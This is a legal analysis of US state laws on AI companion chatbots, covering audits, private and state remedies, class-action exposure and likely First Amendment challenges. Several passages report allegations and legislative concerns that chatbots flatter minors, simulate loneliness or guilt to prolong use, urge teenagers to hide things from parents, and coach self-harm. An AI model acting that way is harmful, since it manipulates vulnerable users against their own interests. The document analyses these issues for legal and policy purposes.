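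Larger companies had other objections. TechNet argued that external audits expose sensitive technical information and aren't necessarily better for safety than thorough internal testing. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition pointed to European audit rules, which it said were expensive and led to continuous auditing. It also warned that employees would be less candid in risk assessments if companies had to publish them.

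Legislators addressed much of this criticism. They required audits every two years instead of every year, added the revenue threshold, kept the full reports confidential, and let operators cover comparable chatbots with one audit or reuse a similar audit done for another law. The cost objection is therefore weak for audits before 2032. It still has some force for the risk assessments and the tests with families, which have no exemption for small firms.

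The case for audits is that outsiders otherwise have to trust the company. Nobody could tell from the published count that Firm B misses 1,050 people a week, but an auditor with access to its test results might find out. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 asked for independent audits that regulators could review. They also wanted academics to be able to test systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval, which Adam's Law doesn't provide for. MLex (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly don't want AI companies to evaluate themselves. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects more audit rules.

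The usefulness of the audits will depend on the standards auditors apply. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Agreement on standards for conversations with distressed teenagers may be hard to reach. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

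The revenue threshold depends on the company's whole revenue, so a large technology company with a little-used chatbot needs an audit, while a popular companion app may not. Yet in the tests by Liao and colleagues, the two companion apps gave crisis referrals far less often than the general assistants did. Many specialised companion apps probably earn less than $500 million a year, and their operators can put off an independent audit until 2032.

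## Who can enforce these laws, and what can they win?

Individuals can sue under the laws of Washington, Oregon and California, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's. Oregon's SB 1546 and California's SB 243 let an injured user recover at least $1,000 per violation. Washington's HB 2225 sets no minimum and limits private suits to economic losses, so suing probably won't help a user who suffers emotional or bodily harm. California's Adam's Law lets families sue for a child's actual losses if the harm is serious enough.

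| Law | Who can sue | What individuals can win | What the state can seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 2225 | People with an economic injury, and the attorney general | Actual damages, which a judge may triple within a $25,000 cap | Up to $7,500 per violation, plus $5,000 in some cases |
| SB 1546 | Anyone a violation has injured | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | No provision |
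| SB 243 | Anyone a violation has injured | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | No provision |
| Adam's Law | Children and their parents for some violations, and public prosecutors | Actual damages | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 for each intentional one |
| Article 47 | The attorney general | Nothing directly | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Article 48 | The attorney general | Nothing directly | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, profits, and the destruction of data and algorithms |

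Wherever individuals can sue, they can also ask for an injunction, a court order that makes the operator stop, and for their attorney's fees.

### Washington's Consumer Protection Act

HB 2225 has no penalties of its own. Instead, the Washington State Legislature declared every violation an unfair or deceptive act under the Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against dishonest business practices. According to the Washington Supreme Court's *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC* (2026), a private plaintiff under that Act must prove five things:

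- an unfair or deceptive act or practice
- that it occurred in trade or commerce
- that it affects the public interest
- an injury to the plaintiff's business or property
- a causal link between the act and the injury

HB 2225 settles the first three elements in advance. If the companion app fails to send the 40-year-old in Seattle a notice, he doesn't have to prove that the omission was deceptive or that it matters to the public. He still has to prove the injury and that the omission caused it.

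A plaintiff who wins can recover actual damages under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090*, the Consumer Protection Act's section on private suits. The judge may increase the award to up to three times the actual damages, but the increased award may not exceed $25,000. A $2,000 loss could lead to a $6,000 award. For small sums, the plaintiff can sue in district court, a lower court that can also triple damages.

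California and Oregon are the states with statutory damages, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists California and Washington. Neither HB 2225 nor the Consumer Protection Act's section on private suits sets a minimum sum. Washington's legislature has set one in another statute, so a court is unlikely to read one into HB 2225. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.154.090*, part of a chapter on immigration services, also makes violations unfair or deceptive acts, but it then gives an injured person actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater.

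Unlike a private plaintiff, Washington's attorney general doesn't have to prove injury or causation, so the state could sue over missed notices without finding a user who had lost money. *RCW 19.86.140* sets a penalty of up to $7,500 for each violation and adds $5,000 for unlawful acts that target or affect people because of characteristics such as age. Violations of HB 2225's rules for minors seem to qualify, though it's unclear from the section whether the $5,000 applies once or to every violation. A company that disobeys an injunction can owe another $125,000.

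Bob Ferguson, who signed HB 2225 as governor, proposed raising the basic penalty from $2,000 to $7,500 when he was attorney general. The Washington State Attorney General's Office said at the time that inflation had cut the value of $2,000 to about $300 in 1970 dollars. The office's next report on whether the maximum penalties deter violations is due by 1 December 2027, eleven months after HB 2225 takes effect.

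### Why emotional and bodily harm may not count in Washington

The words "business or property" exclude much of the harm that led legislators to pass HB 2225. The Washington Supreme Court reads them as covering only economic losses, not personal injury, mental distress, embarrassment or inconvenience. Suppose the character tells the 15-year-old that her friends don't understand her, and she stops seeing them and becomes depressed. The operator may well have violated HB 2225, but she can't recover damages for the depression under the Consumer Protection Act. She can't get an injunction on that basis either, because the same section requires an injury to business or property.

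Medical bills are an economic loss, but when they result from a personal injury, they don't count as an injury to property under the Act. In *Ambach v. French* (2009), a patient who developed a bone infection after shoulder surgery sued under the Act, arguing that she had paid more for the operation than other treatment would have cost. The Washington Supreme Court held that she couldn't separate this expense from her personal injury. It agreed with an earlier decision about a woman who broke her ankle in softball shoes that were unsafe for the game. That court had refused to treat her hospital and rehabilitation costs as an injury to property.

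Suppose the companion app ignores the Seattle teenager's messages about self-harm, and she injures herself and needs $40,000 of hospital treatment. Under the reasoning in these cases, her family probably can't recover the $40,000 through HB 2225. They could still sue for negligence or product liability, as in the earlier wrongful-death cases, and cite the violation as evidence that the operator was careless.

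Even money a user pays directly to a company may not be enough to show an injury. Shawnna Montes bought leggings for $6 because the retailer Aéropostale advertised them as reduced from $12.50. She alleged they had almost never sold at the higher price. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the advertisement was deceptive, but held that she had no injury because she got the leggings she wanted and they were worth what she paid. She might have had a claim if the leggings had been objectively different from those advertised, or worth less.

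Chief Justice Stephens dissented, arguing that deception injures a buyer's property if it leads her to spend money she would otherwise have kept. That view would help a user who bought a subscription because of a violation, but not the depressed teenager, because Stephens agreed that mental distress and personal injury fall outside the Act.

The court decided the case on 2 April 2026, nine days after Ferguson signed HB 2225, so legislators chose the Consumer Protection Act without knowing how the court would treat disappointed buyers. But the Act's exclusion of personal injury was much older, and legislators could have avoided it by giving HB 2225 its own private remedy.

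### The $1,000 remedy in Oregon and California

Oregon's SB 1546 does create a separate remedy. An individual can sue if a violation causes "an ascertainable loss of money or property or other injury in fact." "Injury in fact" is a legal term for a real harm to the plaintiff, as opposed to a general objection to what the company did. The bill doesn't define the term, but the word "other" indicates that harm without a financial loss can be enough. The depressed teenager would therefore have a much better case in Oregon than in Washington.

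She would recover her actual damages or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum matters when a harm is hard to value in money. If she proves that a violation caused her weeks of distress, she doesn't also have to prove that the distress was worth $1,000. If a violation leads to a $40,000 hospital bill, she can claim the full amount.

California's SB 243 sets the same sum and also requires only an "injury in fact". The main difference is that SB 243 lets a successful plaintiff recover reasonable attorney's fees, while SB 1546 leaves those fees to the court's discretion. Neither statute makes a losing plaintiff pay the operator's attorneys.

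In both states, the plaintiff must show that the violation caused the injury. This could be difficult in a case about notices. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly everyone who saw no AI label still knew that they had talked to an AI. An operator would cite such results to argue that a missing notice made no difference. Causation should be easier to prove if the chatbot's character told a teenager to keep talking and she stayed up all night.

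SB 1546 gives Oregon's attorney general no role. It neither authorises the state to sue nor makes a violation a breach of the state's general consumer protection law. Some of its duties may therefore be unenforceable in practice. For example, an operator that never posts its annual count of crisis referrals violates SB 1546, but the missing report probably wouldn't injure any user.

SB 243 has no civil penalties either, as the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out. California's prosecutors may still be able to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them sue over unlawful business practices in general.

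### How Adam's Law changes the remedies in California

Adam's Law explicitly lets the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The maximum for one negligent violation affecting 10,000 children is $50 million. Only the attorney general can also seek an injunction on the state's behalf. Penalties go to the office that brought the case, or to a state enforcement fund if the attorney general brought it, so local prosecutors have a financial reason to sue large operators.

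A child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue too, but only for an "actual harm" that results from certain violations concerning the crisis protocol, usage reminders, default settings, notices and the rules on conduct. Families can also sue over unlawful advertising, but only if the operator failed to take reasonable measures to keep it out of the chatbot's conversations with the child. They can't sue under Adam's Law over a missing risk assessment or a late audit, and they can't use the Unfair Competition Law to get around these limits.

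Some types of harm must also meet a threshold. A financial loss must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which in California generally means distress that a reasonable person could not cope with. Bodily injury has no threshold, so the family of a Los Angeles teenager with a $40,000 hospital bill could seek the full amount if they proved that a violation caused the injury.

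A family suing under Adam's Law can recover for a serious injury, which a user in Washington probably can't. But the family can't recover for a small economic loss, which Washington's law allows.

Adam's Law also ends the $1,000 remedy for violations of the minors' rules, although its text doesn't mention that remedy. SB 243 grants the $1,000 for violations of "this chapter", its own chapter of the Business and Professions Code. Until the end of 2026, that chapter includes the notices, break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors. Adam's Law deletes these rules and puts their replacements in a new chapter, which provides only for actual damages.

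If the app fails to send the 15-year-old in Los Angeles a break reminder in December 2026 and this injures her, SB 243 entitles her to at least $1,000. If it fails to send her one of the new periodic notices in August 2027, she has to prove actual harm above the thresholds and gets no fixed sum. Neither set of notice rules appears to apply from January to June 2027.

The $1,000 remains available for breaches of the duties that stay in SB 243, which include the notice for users whom a chatbot would otherwise mislead, the crisis protocol for all users, and the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. For example, a teenager can still claim it if she is injured because the operator has no crisis protocol. From July 2027, her family could sue over such a failure under both laws.

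Claims over violations in 2026 are less certain. Adam's Law has no clause that expressly preserves them, so an operator could argue that a teenager's claim ended when the legislature deleted the rule it was based on. Her lawyer would answer that she acquired the right to $1,000 when the violation injured her. Families with such claims have good reason to act quickly.

### New York's attorney general

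The New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025), the enforcement rule in Article 47, lets the attorney general seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day for violating the notice or crisis rules. The money goes to the state's suicide prevention fund.

Because the maximum penalty is set per day, an operator whose app sends no notices for 30 days owes at most $450,000, assuming that a court treats the failure as one continuing violation. That limit is the same whether the app has 500 users or five million, so a penalty that could ruin a small operator would hardly affect a large one.

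Article 48 gives the attorney general much stronger remedies. In the version the New York State Senate passed, the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, with no limit tied to the number of days. The attorney general can also seek restitution, which returns money to those who paid it, and damages for the harm caused. Users can't bring a case themselves, but they could receive some of the money the state wins.

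Disgorgement, a remedy that makes a company give up the profits of its violation, could cost far more than the penalties. Article 48 extends it to the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data" and of any algorithm trained on that data. If an operator used a banned feature to draw confessions out of teenagers and then trained its next model on those conversations, the attorney general could ask a judge to order the deletion of both the conversations and the model. Losing a model that took months to train would harm a large developer far more than a $25,000 penalty. The operator could argue that it obtained the data lawfully even if the feature was illegal, since Article 48 mainly restricts what a chatbot does and contains few rules on collecting data.

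The attorney general can act before any harm occurs because Article 48 also covers a person who "is about to" violate it. The office must run a website where the public can report suspected violations. The court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would otherwise frustrate recovery.

Article 48 may not reach individual executives as easily. It defines a "responsible party" to include any individual who controls an operator's compliance, but never uses the term again. An earlier draft may have given such people duties. Under the final text, the attorney general would have to show that the executive personally engaged in the unlawful practice.

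Article 48 also voids contract terms that waive or burden liability for violations. The other three states' statutes have no similar clause, though it would be more useful there, where an operator's terms of service could require users to go to private arbitration individually.

### A $120 subscription after ten missed notices

Suppose the app clearly labels itself as AI and its operator knows that the teenager is 15. The timer for later reminders breaks, and the app fails to send her ten required reminders. She then spends $120 of her savings on a yearly subscription. She says that she would have used the app less and kept her money if the reminders had arrived.

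If she uses the app during her usual hours of 18:00 to 22:00 and the opening notices fail too, the app would miss ten notices by the third evening in Seattle and by the fifth in New York City. It would take ten evenings in Portland, where only the break reminder at 21:00 has a fixed interval. The same would be true in Los Angeles under SB 243's rules for minors. The table counts only the violations that affect her and does not consider constitutional defences.

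| City and period | What she could win | What the state could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, from 1 January 2027 | $120, or up to $360 if the judge triples it, but perhaps nothing | Up to $75,000, or $125,000 if the extra penalty applies to each violation |
| Portland, from 1 January 2027 | $1,000 to $10,000 | No penalty under SB 1546 |
| Los Angeles, until 31 December 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | No penalty under SB 243 |
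| Los Angeles, 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing |
| Los Angeles, from 1 July 2027 | Nothing for the $120 alone | Up to $50,000 for negligence or $150,000 for intentional violations |
| New York City, already in force | Nothing directly | Up to $75,000 for five days |

In Seattle, the operator would compare her to the buyer of the leggings, because she wanted a year of the companion app and received it. Her best answer is that a chatbot without the notices HB 2225 requires is objectively different from a lawful one and worth less. That argument is stronger if the app's advertising promised regular reminders. The court also limited its answer to standard products whose market value is easy to check, such as leggings. A $360 claim alone would give a lawyer little reason to take the case, but the operator would have to pay reasonable attorney's fees if she won.

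In Portland, the $120 is plainly a loss of money, so she mainly has to prove that she wouldn't have spent it if the reminders had come. If she succeeds, she gets the fixed sum instead of the $120. That sum is $1,000 if a court treats the broken timer as one violation, or $10,000, about 83 times her loss, if it counts each missed reminder.

The same calculation applies in Los Angeles to reminders missed before 2027, if her claim survives the deletion of the old rule. From July 2027, her $120 would not be enough to sue, because Adam's Law requires more than $1,000 in financial harm. She could sue only if the violation had also caused serious emotional distress or another actual harm.

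In New York City, she can report the failure to the attorney general but can't sue under Article 47. Any penalty would go to the suicide prevention fund. A judge might order a refund as one of the "other remedies" that Article 47 allows.

In Seattle and New York City, the 40-year-old would be in much the same position as the teenager. In Portland and Los Angeles he would have no claim, because the operator of a clearly labelled app owes him no notices there.

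### What counts as one violation?

The Portland teenager's possible award varies tenfold because neither SB 1546 nor SB 243 defines a "violation". A court could count each missed notice, each evening or each affected user. The same problem arises if the character flatters a teenager in forty messages, or if an operator without a working crisis protocol fails six times to refer the same user to crisis services.

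The wording of Oregon's SB 1546 slightly favours counting each missed break reminder as a separate violation. The bill requires a reminder "at a minimum of every three hours", so an operator that sends none breaches a separate duty each time the interval passes. The operator would argue that it made a single software mistake and that legislators can't have wanted damages so far above the loss.

How violations are counted matters most in a class action, where one or a few people sue on behalf of many with the same complaint. Suppose an operator fails to send ten required reminders to each of 10,000 teenagers in Oregon, and each then buys the $120 subscription. Their combined loss is $1.2 million. Statutory damages are $10 million if each teenager counts as one violation, or $100 million if each missed reminder does. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns operators of this "aggregated litigation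 risk" under California's SB 243.

The largest figure overstates the risk, because plaintiffs in a class action under either law must show that the violation caused their injury. Some of the 10,000 teenagers would have bought the subscription even with the reminders, so the violation didn't injure them. An operator would argue that the court must examine each purchase separately, a standard objection to class actions. It could also invoke an arbitration clause. But an operator that faces even a small chance of a $100 million judgment may prefer to settle a weak claim.

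Washington largely avoids this problem in private suits, because its damages depend on the loss rather than the number of violations. Its $7,500 state penalty does depend on that number, as does the penalty in Adam's Law, which multiplies the number of violations by the number of affected children. The uncertainty matters less in state cases, because $7,500 and $15,000 are maximums and a judge can impose less. SB 1546 and SB 243 set $1,000 as a minimum, and neither mentions a power to reduce it.

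### The dispute over private suits

In a letter quoted by Axios, the Washington Liability Reform Coalition asked Ferguson for a partial veto, saying it wanted "agency rulemaking or coordinated enforcement" to define the standards instead of private lawsuits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had taken a similar position on SB 243.

A partial veto could hardly have given the coalition what it wanted. HB 2225's only enforcement section covers both private suits and the attorney general's powers. Washington's constitution lets the governor veto whole sections of a bill like this one, but not parts of a section. If Ferguson had vetoed the section, he would have removed the attorney general's powers along with the private suits. HB 2225 doesn't authorise any agency to write rules.

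The Reason Foundation objected to vague terms such as "excessive praise" and "suggestive dialogue". It predicted that courts would have to decide what they mean from tone, context and intent, and that companies would restrict harmless conversation to be safe. It proposed a defence for operators that take reasonable steps to give notice, stop the chatbot from claiming to be human and refer users in crisis to help. But the defence excluded the rules on sexual content and manipulation, which contain the vague terms, so it wouldn't have protected an operator that misjudged what counts as excessive praise. Legislators didn't adopt the proposal.

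Vague wording causes trouble whether an attorney general or a private plaintiff sues, because both have to rely on the same text. But an attorney general's office can publish guidance, warn a company first or ignore a trivial breach. A private plaintiff with a possible $10,000 award has less reason to refrain from suing.

Supporters of private suits argue that a realistic prospect of being sued would discourage operators from making chatbots manipulative. In The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, a witness argued that developers had built manipulation into chatbots on purpose because it raised their usage numbers and existing law didn't stop them. An attorney general's office has a limited budget and many other industries to watch, so it may never act against a small companion app. Private suits also compensate the injured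 person, whereas most of the penalties go to the state.

Both sides' arguments are weaker in Washington than the dispute over the veto suggests. Requiring an economic loss excludes many trivial claims, but it also excludes the families supporters most wanted to help. Both arguments are stronger in Oregon, where the fixed $1,000 could attract claims over technical failures, but SB 1546 itself provides no means of enforcement other than private suits.

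Adam's Law is a compromise between the two positions. Its thresholds exclude the $120 claim, but families can still sue over serious harm, and prosecutors can pursue a failure that harms many children slightly. Its weakness is that a child with moderate distress and no large expense depends entirely on a prosecutor deciding to act.

### Enforcement so far

Of the six statutes, only SB 243 and Article 47 were in force in 2026. The year's most prominent state lawsuits against chatbot companies came from other states. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which develops Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky was not among the twelve states that had passed companion chatbot laws by September.

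In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts under general consumer protection laws, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). An activist quoted by the Associated Press called this the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company.

Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI responded that it has built in protections for children and continues to improve them, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That figure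 is a weak answer to the complaints, because the average could be that low even if a small group of teenagers used ChatGPT for hours.

Arizona's allegation about secrecy closely matches the sixth technique on HB 2225's list, encouraging minors to withhold information from trusted adults. Under a general consumer law, a state has to persuade a court that such conduct is unfair or deceptive. From January 2027, Washington's attorney general could skip that argument if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. Washington would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable measures, and that either the company knew the user was a minor or the chatbot was directed to minors.

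General consumer laws can still produce very large settlements. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska sued OpenAI without waiting for their companion chatbot laws to take effect in 2027.

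## Could courts or Congress set these laws aside?

No one is known to have challenged any of the six statutes in court as of early December 2026. If companies sue, the notice requirements should be the easiest rules to defend, and Article 48's bans on personal opinions and flattery the hardest. Washington's ban on excessive praise falls between them. Congress could override all six laws with one statute but hasn't done so. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws can't repeal a state law by itself.

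### Why challenges may still come

A suit against the chatbot laws may have been filed with little notice, but NetChoice, the trade association most likely to sue, spent the autumn on social media laws. On 13 November it challenged a New York law that will make websites show mental health warnings written by the state (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). It also brought a similar suit against California's AB 56 (Bilyk, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, 2026), and it had sued Minnesota in April (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Social Media Health Label Law Hit by NetChoice Suit*, 2026). NetChoice filed the New York and California suits shortly before those laws were due to take effect. HB 2225, SB 1546 and Article 48 all take effect on 1 January 2027, so suits against them may follow soon.

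A company that wants to block a law in advance normally sues the official who enforces it. That works in New York, where the attorney general enforces both statutes. It may not work in Oregon, because SB 1546 gives no state official the power to enforce it. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court largely refused to let abortion clinics challenge a Texas law in advance because private individuals enforced it. An operator in Oregon may therefore have to wait until a user sues, then argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional. In Washington, an injunction against the attorney general might not stop private suits.

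### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech or compel it. If a chatbot's output isn't speech, a state needs little more than a rational reason to regulate it. If it is speech, the test depends on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Required factual notice about a product | The notice is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate aim such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome |
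| Rule that burdens speech without targeting its content (intermediate scrutiny) | The rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary |
| Rule that restricts speech because of its content (strict scrutiny) | The rule serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive rule would work |

The first American case on whether a chatbot's output is speech, Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, left the question open. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The law firm Davis+Gilbert explains that humans talk to each other through game characters,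 and that Conway wasn't convinced chatbots communicate in a similar way.

Conway also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". This part of the ruling may matter more for the six statutes, because an adult who uses a companion app could have a constitutional interest in reading its output even if that output expresses nothing of the language model's own.

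Goldman (2025), a law professor, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling on speech is plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and the only real question is who the speaker is. Goldman suggests that Character AI relied on users' rights so that it could still deny being the publisher in other cases, such as a defamation suit. That choice gave up some of its best arguments, since companies have First Amendment rights of their own. FIRE, a free speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about a new technology can become defaults that last for decades.

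On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a language model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because the model generates it by statistical methods. The clinic noted that copyright law also doesn't protect works without a human author. It warned that constitutional protection would keep courts and legislatures from dealing with harms specific to language models.

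The Garcia case settled before a higher court could rule. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance. The next ruling may come from Florida, where OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

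For the six statutes, the argument that output is speech looks stronger. Article 48 penalises a company because a sentence expresses an opinion or a compliment, and it is hard to describe that as anything but a restriction on speech. Treating output as something other than speech would also give states a great deal of power. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, an expert named Branum warns that without protection, a government could allow only chatbots that recognise two genders. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise prefers treating output as speech to letting the government decide what AI may produce.

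States could reply that they are regulating a product. Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Article 48's term "unsafe AI companion features" fits the product argument, as do California's time limits, which apply whatever the character writes. But Article 48 defines most of these features by what the output conveys, so the label alone is unlikely to persuade a court. Goldman considers the distinction between product and expression illusory, because an app's design is part of its developer's expression.

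### Would the required notices survive?

The lenient test for notices comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility because the state was compelling only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services.

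Washington's hourly notice to minors states an undisputed fact. The warnings NetChoice is currently suing over are open to dispute, because researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* mentions that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

An operator's best argument is that a conversation isn't an advertisement. If the character's lines have full First Amendment protection, an hourly notice resembles a rule that a novel must remind readers in every chapter that the hero isn't real. The operator would add that the notice prevents little deception, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests. It could also call the repetition unduly burdensome, citing a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, Oregon and California, blocked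 a San Francisco health warning that would have filled 20% of each soda advertisement.

Washington could answer that the notice describes the company's product and doesn't alter the character's own words. In another 2019 case, the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to give customers a notice about exposure to radio waves, extending the lenient test beyond advertisements and the prevention of deception. In *Zauderer*, Ohio did not have to survey the public to prove that people were confused. One sentence an hour is a small burden, so Washington would probably win.

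The notices for adults in California and Oregon are safer still, because operators must give them only where a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Break reminders are somewhat more vulnerable to challenge, since "take a break" is advice and not a fact. So is SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, because it expresses a judgment about the product, which makes it more like the mental health warnings.

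California's Senate Judiciary Committee examined a draft of Adam's Law in April 2026 and considered its notices a minimal imposition. It also defended the limits on advertising to children, arguing that an advertisement inside a chat can feel like a friend's recommendation even though it is paid for. However, its First Amendment analysis didn't discuss the bans on sycophancy and other outputs, which are harder to defend.

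### Can a state ban praise, flattery and opinions?

A state can't restrict speech to minors simply because it thinks the speech is bad for them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) uses the case to argue that chatbot output is speech too.

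Sexual material is the main exception. Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), states have been able to keep minors from material that is obscene for them, even if adults may buy it. The rule against "obscene matter" in Adam's Law is therefore hard to challenge in court. Washington's rule extends to "suggestive dialogue", which gives teenagers more protection but makes the rule easier to challenge.

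*Brown* is the natural starting point for Washington's ban on excessive praise, because the ban isn't about sexual content. An operator would argue that praise is lawful speech, that the ban depends on what the character writes, and that the 15-year-old has a right to hear it. The evidence has the same weakness as California's did in *Brown*, since Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophancy increases users' trust doesn't establish that praise harms teenagers. The operator could also point to California's time limits and parental controls as ways to curb overuse without restricting praise.

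The state's best answer is that the ban covers a technique for keeping a child on a commercial product. It applies only to excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and only to operators that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent it. The law still allows ordinary praise, such as telling a teenager that her poem is good. A court could accept this as a narrow rule against manipulation, but *Brown* makes the outcome uncertain. Washington's ban on simulated loneliness when a minor logs off is easier to defend, because a program's claim to be lonely is false and is designed to keep the child online.

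New York could make a similar argument for Article 48's ban on personal opinions. Chatbots presumably have no personal tastes, so one that tells a teenager "I like the second poem" could mislead her about what she is talking to, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. She also loses little information under the ban, since the chatbot can still tell her that the second poem has a stronger rhythm.

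Operators would reply that New York's ban applies even if the user asked for the opinion and knows she is talking to an AI. The ban covers opinions on politics and religion as well as poems, and such opinions are at the centre of what the First Amendment protects. Article 47 also already requires a less restrictive remedy, a notice that the chatbot isn't human. New York could answer that research has found little benefit from such notices, but that would weaken the case for requiring them.

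New York's ban on flattery is the most vulnerable of these provisions to challenge. It has no threshold like Washington's "excessive", applies whatever the purpose of the praise and offers no defence for reasonable measures. Under strict scrutiny, New York would have to explain why a narrower rule wouldn't work, and an operator could cite Washington's as an example. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites the sponsor's memo, which describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and make them feel guilty. That is a good reason to ban guilt trips, but it doesn't explain why the law also bans praise as mild as "Great question!"

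A court could strike down even a ban on encouraging suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. That case concerned messages between adults. A state has a much stronger interest in protecting minors, so these bans are more likely to survive than bans on flattery.

### What the rulings on age checks and social media imply

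Recent rulings on state laws that protect minors online have gone both ways:

| Law | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 689, on social media access | Federal trial court, March 2025 | The court blocked it permanently |
| Texas age checks for pornography sites | Supreme Court, June 2025 | The court upheld it |
| Mississippi age checks for social media | Supreme Court, August 2025 | The state may enforce it during the lawsuit |
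| California SB 976, on addictive feeds | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | The court let most of it stand |
| Arkansas Act 901, on harmful design features | Federal trial court, December 2025 | The court blocked it provisionally |
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | The court rejected a broad challenge, but parts remain blocked |
| Ohio limits on minors' social media use | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | The court ruled for the state |

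The Texas case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, helps New York only in part. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the Texas age checks restricted access to material that is obscene for minors. Article 48 requires a check before an adult can use certain features, such as a memory for personal matters, and most of these features have nothing to do with sex. An operator could argue that the law makes adults give up some privacy to have a lawful conversation. New York's best reply is that the chatbot stays open to everyone, that only certain features require a check, and that the state's temporary standard requires a method that works without government identification or preserves anonymity.

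Courts have started to allow age checks beyond pornography. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025) describes the Mississippi order, after which Bluesky and Nextdoor said they would block users in the state. That order was only temporary, and Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with it, wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The Ohio ruling helps the states more. Techdirt, a technology blog that opposes such laws, accused the court of falling for a moral panic and predicted that age verification would keep spreading. But NetChoice reports two wins in Arkansas, so the law remains unsettled. California's phone signal should be easier to defend than New York's checks, because adults only have to state their age once.

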